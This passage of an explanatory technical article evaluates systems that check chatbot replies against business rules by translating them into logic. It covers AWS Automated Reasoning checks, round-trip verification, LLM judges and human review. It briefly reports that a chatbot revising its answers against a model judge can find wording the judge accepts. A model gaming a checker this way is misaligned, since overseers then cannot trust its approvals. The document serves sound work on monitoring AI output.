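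The 5% and the 88% are not the translator's error rate and accuracy. A translator that gets 12% of its sentences wrong might have a false alarm rate far below 5%, because most of its errors would concern details that don't affect the verdict, such as delivery times or opening hours. Of the errors that do affect it, only invented claims and lost exceptions lead to false alarms. The false alarm rate still rises with the number of rules, since each new rule gives the checker another way to wrongly flag an acceptable answer.

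## Testing the translation and deciding when to trust it

The percentages in those two calculations were assumptions. To replace them with measurements from its own chats, a company needs a set of messages for which people have written down the correct facts.

### A test on real chats

The test starts with a random sample of whole conversations, because a reply such as "Yes, it is" means nothing without the question. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 1% of answers break a rule, 1,000 answers contain only about ten violations. A translator that makes no mistakes in 300 messages could still have an error rate of about 1%, since a translator with that rate has a 5% chance of making none. The company can add a second sample of messages that mention the environment, but it should report those results separately because slogans are much rarer in ordinary chat.

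Two people then independently write the facts for each message, using the checker's vocabulary and `other` for anything it can't express. They don't see the translator's output, because people easily accept a plausible fact that is already on the screen.

The share of messages on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose each person finds a green claim in 10% of the messages. If they chose those messages at random, they would still agree on 82% of them, mostly that there was no claim. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

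```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

If they actually agree on 90% of the messages, kappa is (0.90 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When kappa is low, the vocabulary or the instructions are probably unclear, and scoring a translator against the result makes little sense.

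The two people discuss each disagreement afterwards. If a sentence really has two readings, the test should accept either. Published test sets need checking too. Saha and colleagues removed 48.43% of the data from existing sets for translation into temporal logic because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

The company can now compute three scores. Coverage is the share of messages that the translator handles without abstaining. Equivalence is the share of those messages for which its facts are logically equivalent to the human version. For simple facts, a program can compare the two lists after applying the synonym table and rules such as replacing `neg(neg(p))` with `p`. For formulas with "if" or "all", a solver can search for a situation in which one version is true and the other false. If none exists, the two are equivalent. Coverage and equivalence should be read together, because a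 translator can get perfect equivalence by abstaining on every difficult sentence.

The last score is the share of verdicts that change:

```
changed = chats where check(translate(X)) differs from check(human(X))
          ------------------------------------------------------------
                                  all chats
```

Both sets of facts go through the same checker, so any difference comes from the translation. A third person should judge the replies from the chat, without seeing any facts. If that person disagrees with the verdict based on the human-written facts, the vocabulary or the rules probably need work. The company would find cases this way like the misleading answer about electricity, where the facts were all correct.

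### Pairs of sentences that differ in one word

A random sample may contain very few sentences with "not" or "may", so the company should write some itself, in pairs:

- "ProductX is recyclable" and "ProductX is not recyclable"
- "ProductX is environmentally friendly" and "ProductX may be environmentally friendly"
- "Yes, it is" and "No, it isn't", after the same question

A pair counts as correct only if both translations are correct. A translator that ignores "not" gets one sentence in the first pair right but gets no credit for the pair.

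These small words can affect the verdict more than the rest of a reply. In the following made-up test, 20 replies each contain nine facts about price, stock or delivery and one about the environment. The rule forbids plain green claims but allows denials and hedged claims.

| | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about price, stock and delivery | 180 of 180 right | 140 of 180 right |
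| Plain green claims | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claims with "not" | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claims with "may" | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All facts | 190 of 200 (95%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Verdicts | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

Translator A gets 95% of the facts right but half of the verdicts wrong, because it translates every denial and hedge as a violation. Translator B makes four times as many mistakes, but none of them concern the rule. If B makes two mistakes in each reply, its equivalence score is zero even though all its verdicts are right. The score is still useful, because B's verdicts will get worse as soon as the company adds a rule about prices.

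### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has sold a checker of this general kind since August 2025. A customer uploads a policy document, such as a staff handbook, and language models extract variables and rules from it. People can then inspect and correct the rules. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, one rule is:

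```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The notation puts each operator before its arguments, so the rule means that full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months can take parental leave. Each variable holds a yes/no value, a number or a choice from a fixed list. Unlike the predicates in a logic program, the variables take no arguments.

In the same example, a full-time employee who joined 18 months ago asks whether they can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. Language models translate the exchange into two premises, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and one claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. A solver then tests whether the claim follows from the premises and the rules. Here it does, so the result is VALID.

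Several models translate each exchange independently, and the solver compares their translations by meaning, so "more than 12" and "not 12 or less" count as the same. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations support the same "if these premises, then this claim" statement. A translation doesn't count as support if it makes the premises impossible, because impossible premises imply anything. If two of three models agree and the third translates the answer as its opposite, the two versions score 2/3 and 1/3.

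The customer sets a threshold for this score. A higher threshold makes wrong translations less likely but leaves more messages without a definite result. The possible results are:

| Result | Meaning | What AWS advises |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the premises and rules | Send the reply, but look at any untranslated parts |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts them | Rewrite or block the reply |
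| SATISFIABLE | The claim may be true or false, depending on something unstated | Add the missing condition, ask the user, or send the reply with a caveat |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules | Check the message, then the policy |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few models agree | Improve the descriptions of the variables or ask the user |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text fits no variable | Add variables, or filter out text on other subjects |
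| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the policy is too large or complicated | Shorten or simplify it |

If a reply contains several claims, the worst result counts for the whole reply. AWS ranks TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS as worse than INVALID, which makes sense because an ambiguous translation gives the solver no reliable input.

The prototype by Dyoub and colleagues has no equivalent of Amazon's SATISFIABLE result. Suppose a shop's policy lets staff call a product environmentally friendly only if it has an ecolabel, and a chatbot tells an employee that they can use the phrase for ProductX. If nobody has mentioned an ecolabel, an ASP program with negation as failure treats ProductX as having none. Amazon's solver uses classical logic, which leaves the question open. It therefore returns SATISFIABLE, meaning that the chatbot's answer depends on whether ProductX has an ecolabel.

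The main danger is that the translation omits something important and the result is still VALID. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". Suppose the policy accepts late homework with a doctor's note and has the variables `hasDoctorsNote` and `canSubmitLate`, but none for whether the note is genuine. The translation then leaves out "fake", and the result may be VALID. AWS warns that a VALID result covers only the translated parts. It says the system will "likely" list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, but an application that reads only the VALID result would still accept the excuse.

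Similarly, if a shop's chatbot writes "You can return ProductX within 30 days, and it's environmentally friendly", the service may find the returns claim VALID and leave the environmental claim unchecked. The service also can't tell whether a reply is off-topic. It only reports its findings, so the company using it has to write the program that decides whether to send the reply.

### What "up to 99%" counts

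AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its announcement *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), but doesn't explain there what it measured. Its launch post is titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). Byron Cook, who works on automated reasoning at Amazon, repeated the figure in February 2026 in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*.

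Cook also co-wrote *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* with An, Bayless and colleagues, and this paper does report measurements. CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, lists it in *Accepted Papers* for 2026 as an industrial experience report or case study. An earlier version with the same title, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), appeared three months after the product announcement.

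The main test used 563 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents. Of the answers, 377 were correct. The group made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion. It ran each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 verdicts, and used rules that no person had corrected. The main measure was what the group calls soundness:

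```
soundness = 1 - (wrong approvals / all verdicts)
```

When three models all had to agree, the system wrongly approved ten answers, giving it a soundness of 99.4%. But that percentage is calculated over all answers, including the correct ones, which can't be wrongly approved. In this test, a program that approved everything would have a soundness of 67%, and one that approved nothing would have 100%.

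An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can raise its soundness score by abstaining, and they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the system approved, which was 14.9%. The system was right 42.4% of the time, where being right means approving a correct answer or not approving an incorrect one.

Soundness is the only one of Amazon's scores in this main test that reaches 99%, though the advertised figure may come from another test. A customer who reads "detecting correct responses" would probably expect the service to recognise 99 out of 100 correct answers, but in this test it recognised about 15 out of 100.

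The system accepts low recall because, in a regulated industry, a wrong approval can do more harm than a delay. A reply it doesn't approve can go back to the chatbot for rewriting or to a person. After people spent several hours correcting the rules extracted from an airline's refund policy, the system approved 20 of 44 correct answers instead of 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none out of 18. That test was small, though, and the group had already used some of the cases while correcting the rules.

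Requiring a confidence score of 1.0, which means that all three translations agree, only modestly reduced the share of approved answers that were wrong. With a single translation, the system approved 344 answers, of which 27 (7.8%) were wrong. When all three had to agree, it approved 179, of which ten (5.6%) were wrong. Some of these errors may come from the extracted rules, and comparing translations can't detect those.

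### Translating back into English

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require several models. The method translates a sentence into logic, translates the formula back into English, and translates that English into logic again. Each step is a separate call to a language model, with no memory of the earlier calls. If a solver finds that the first and last formulas are equivalent, the sentence passes. If not, a model looks for the first step that went wrong and tries to repair it, up to three times.

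They tested the method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law:

| Rules | Model | Passed at first | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 nearly always attributed errors to the first step, partly because the prompt instructed it to examine that step first. When Claude located the errors instead and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the last figure rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

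These percentages show only how often two formulas matched. To estimate how often the formulas were right, the researchers had a small language model compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. Across the four combinations in the table, the model labeled the two texts unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the rules that passed after repair and 31% of those that failed. The figure was also 15% for rules that passed before any repair, so the repairs don't seem to have produced matches by making the translations worse.

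One of the researchers also read 25 of the formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. In this small sample, a pass was good evidence that the formula was faithful, but most failures were false alarms about the first formula, which can be correct and still fail because a later step goes wrong.

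The method also has a blind spot, which is easy to see in a sales chat:

1. The chatbot writes "ProductX may be environmentally friendly".
2. The translator drops "may" and outputs `has(productX, environmentally_friendly)`.
3. The model turns this into "ProductX is environmentally friendly".
4. The translator outputs `has(productX, environmentally_friendly)` again.

The two facts match, so the sentence passes. Only a comparison of the two English sentences would reveal the missing "may". Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect an omission that both translations share. *VeriTrans* (2026), another system that translates English into logic, also uses a round trip and has an adjustable standard for accepting a translation, but a stricter standard would not restore the "may" either.

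### When agreement is a shared mistake

Agreement between models has the same weakness. If three translators each get 10% of messages wrong and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.1% of messages. If they always fail on the same messages in the same way, all three will be wrong on 10%, and comparing their translations will catch none of the errors.

Real translators are probably somewhere in between. They have learned from much of the same text, and the checker gives them the same prompt and vocabulary. If the vocabulary has no word for "fake", all three may leave it out, in which case the confidence will be 1.0. The company can measure this on its test set by counting how often the translators agree with each other but not with the human facts.

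A check that works differently from the translating model is more useful than a second, similar model. Clark and Katz's grammar-based system, for example, lists a sentence's readings without a language model. It distinguishes "no reading matches" from "the check was inconclusive", but it can still be wrong if the grammar allows a reading that no speaker would intend.

A language model can also compare the sentence with its translation. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works for university-level mathematics. Models translated statements into the proof language Lean, and two other models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, graded each translation from 0 to 10. A translation passed if Lean could read it and both judges gave it at least 9.

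In an audit of 59 translations, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54. Its approvals were reliable, with 44 of 46 correct, but of the seven translations that Lean could read and the judges rejected, the reviewers found only four to be wrong. The second judge, Gemini, changed little, because it accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Zhang and colleagues point out that this agreement isn't independent confirmation, since different language models tend to make the same errors.

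The judges seemed much less reliable when the translators improved. GPT-5.2 alone rejected 54 translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only four of them. The review had missed about one error in six in an earlier comparison with human reviewers, and Claude was reviewing some of its own translations. However, Lean also proved that nine pairs of translations were equivalent, although GPT-5.2 had given the two translations in each pair different grades.

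The reason is the same as for the false alarms that reach a manager. Let `e` be the share of translations that are wrong, `f` the share of correct ones that the judge rejects, and `m` the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are justified is then:

```
e(1 - m) / (e(1 - m) + (1 - e)f)
```

If `f` and `m` are both 10% and 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are justified. If only 1% of the translations are wrong, only 8% of the rejections are justified, even though the judge is as good as before. A company that switches to a better translator therefore has to test its judge again.

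### Letting a model judge the chat directly

If a language model has to check the translation anyway, it could instead read the chat and the rule and judge whether the chat follows the rule. This is much simpler to set up, and it avoids the vocabulary problem because the model can consider a hedge, an earlier question or an unusual phrase without needing a predicate for it. For a narrow rule, a small classifier trained on labelled messages may be enough. It would be cheaper and faster, but the company would need new labels whenever the rule changed.

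A solver helps most when rules interact. In an example from An and colleagues, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but using them caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says they don't have enough money.

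Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved this answer. They calculated a price of $35.75 and assumed that credits would only raise it. The solver found that $15 in credits lowers it to about $35.34. Newer models might find this too, but a solver doesn't depend on noticing the right combination, as long as the translation and the rules are correct.

Amazon's main test also included direct judges based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and SelfCheckGPT, a method that checks an answer for consistency with other answers from a model:

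| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Three model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| One model judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 83.8% |

Amazon's system made the fewest wrong approvals of the four, but it also approved far fewer answers. If 179 of the three judges' 396 approvals were kept at random, to match the number Amazon's system gave, about 14 would be wrong, for a soundness of 99.2%. Amazon's system made ten errors, and the difference could easily be chance. The test also comes from the company that sells the system, and the researchers note that their altered answers may differ from the mistakes real chatbots make.

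The solver did better than the judges when a chatbot could revise its answers in response to the check. The test used 14 questions whose answers weren't in the documents. After up to ten revisions, Amazon's system approved one of the 14 final answers, the three judges together approved nine, and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, approved all 14. A chatbot that keeps revising can find wording that a judge accepts, but this seems harder with a solver.

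*Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, cited here as *Position* (2026), argues more generally for solvers. Even strong model judges accept too many wrong answers to meet a 1% limit, whereas a solver guarantees that its conclusions follow from the formula it is given. That guarantee doesn't cover the translation from chat to formula, as Amazon's ten wrong approvals show.

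The two approaches can also be combined. When An and colleagues gave the three judges the extracted rules instead of the original document, wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18, but correct approvals also fell, from 304 to 259. *VERAFI* (2025), a system for financial questions, puts the formal rules into the chatbot's prompt so that it can follow them while it writes. That may prevent some violations, but it doesn't check whether the chatbot complied.

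### What to do with each answer

For each message, the company has to decide whether to accept the translation, ask again, abstain or involve a person. Accepting the translation only allows the checker to use the facts, and the checker may still find a violation. A reasonable minimum for acceptance is that the facts pass the format check, the translators agree, and every part of the message that might matter to a rule has been translated.

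After a format error, it makes sense to ask the translator again, but only once or twice, because needing many attempts is a reason to distrust the result. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, feedback from Lean raised the share of translations that Lean could read by 49 percentage points, but translations that failed the test of meaning made up 22 of those points. With this feedback, 83% of the translations that took one or two steps passed that test, compared with 12% of those that took 19 to 24.

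If a client writes "I want a green one", the chatbot can also ask whether they mean the colour. If a reply is missing a condition, the chatbot can rewrite it. In Amazon's revision tests, the company's own system approved a rewritten version within five rounds for 83% of the INVALID answers and 69% of the SATISFIABLE ones, but for only 25% of those with an ambiguous translation. For ambiguous translations, improving the vocabulary worked better than rewriting the answer.

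If the translation is still uncertain, the translator should abstain, and the message should not count as approved. If replies are checked before the client sees them, the chatbot can send a prepared answer in the meantime. In a system like the prototype, where the client has already read the reply, the translator can only queue it for a person to review.

Which messages go to a person depends on the costs. Let `p` be the probability that the checker has missed a violation, `C` the cost of a missed violation, and `R` the cost of a review. If the reviewer would catch the violation, a review is worthwhile when:

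```
p × C > R
```

If a missed violation costs €200 and a review costs €2, the company should review every message for which `p`, the probability that the checker missed a violation, is above 1%. It has to estimate `p` from the test set, as the share of messages with the same confidence score for which the checker missed a violation. It can't use one minus the confidence score, because that would be zero whenever the translators agree.

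The test set has to resemble ordinary chat, because the share of wrong answers in it affects how often approvals are wrong. In Amazon's test, a third of all answers were wrong, and 5.6% of the answers the system approved were wrong. If only 1% of answers were wrong and the system still approved the same shares of correct and wrong answers, about 0.1% of the answers it approved would be wrong. But out of 10,000 answers, it would withhold approval from about 8,400 correct ones, far too many for people to review.

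Finally, people should review a small random sample of the messages that the system accepts. If the translators make the same mistake, their translations will match, and no person would otherwise see the message. Each mistranslated message the reviewers find can go into the test set, together with a sentence that differs from it by one word.
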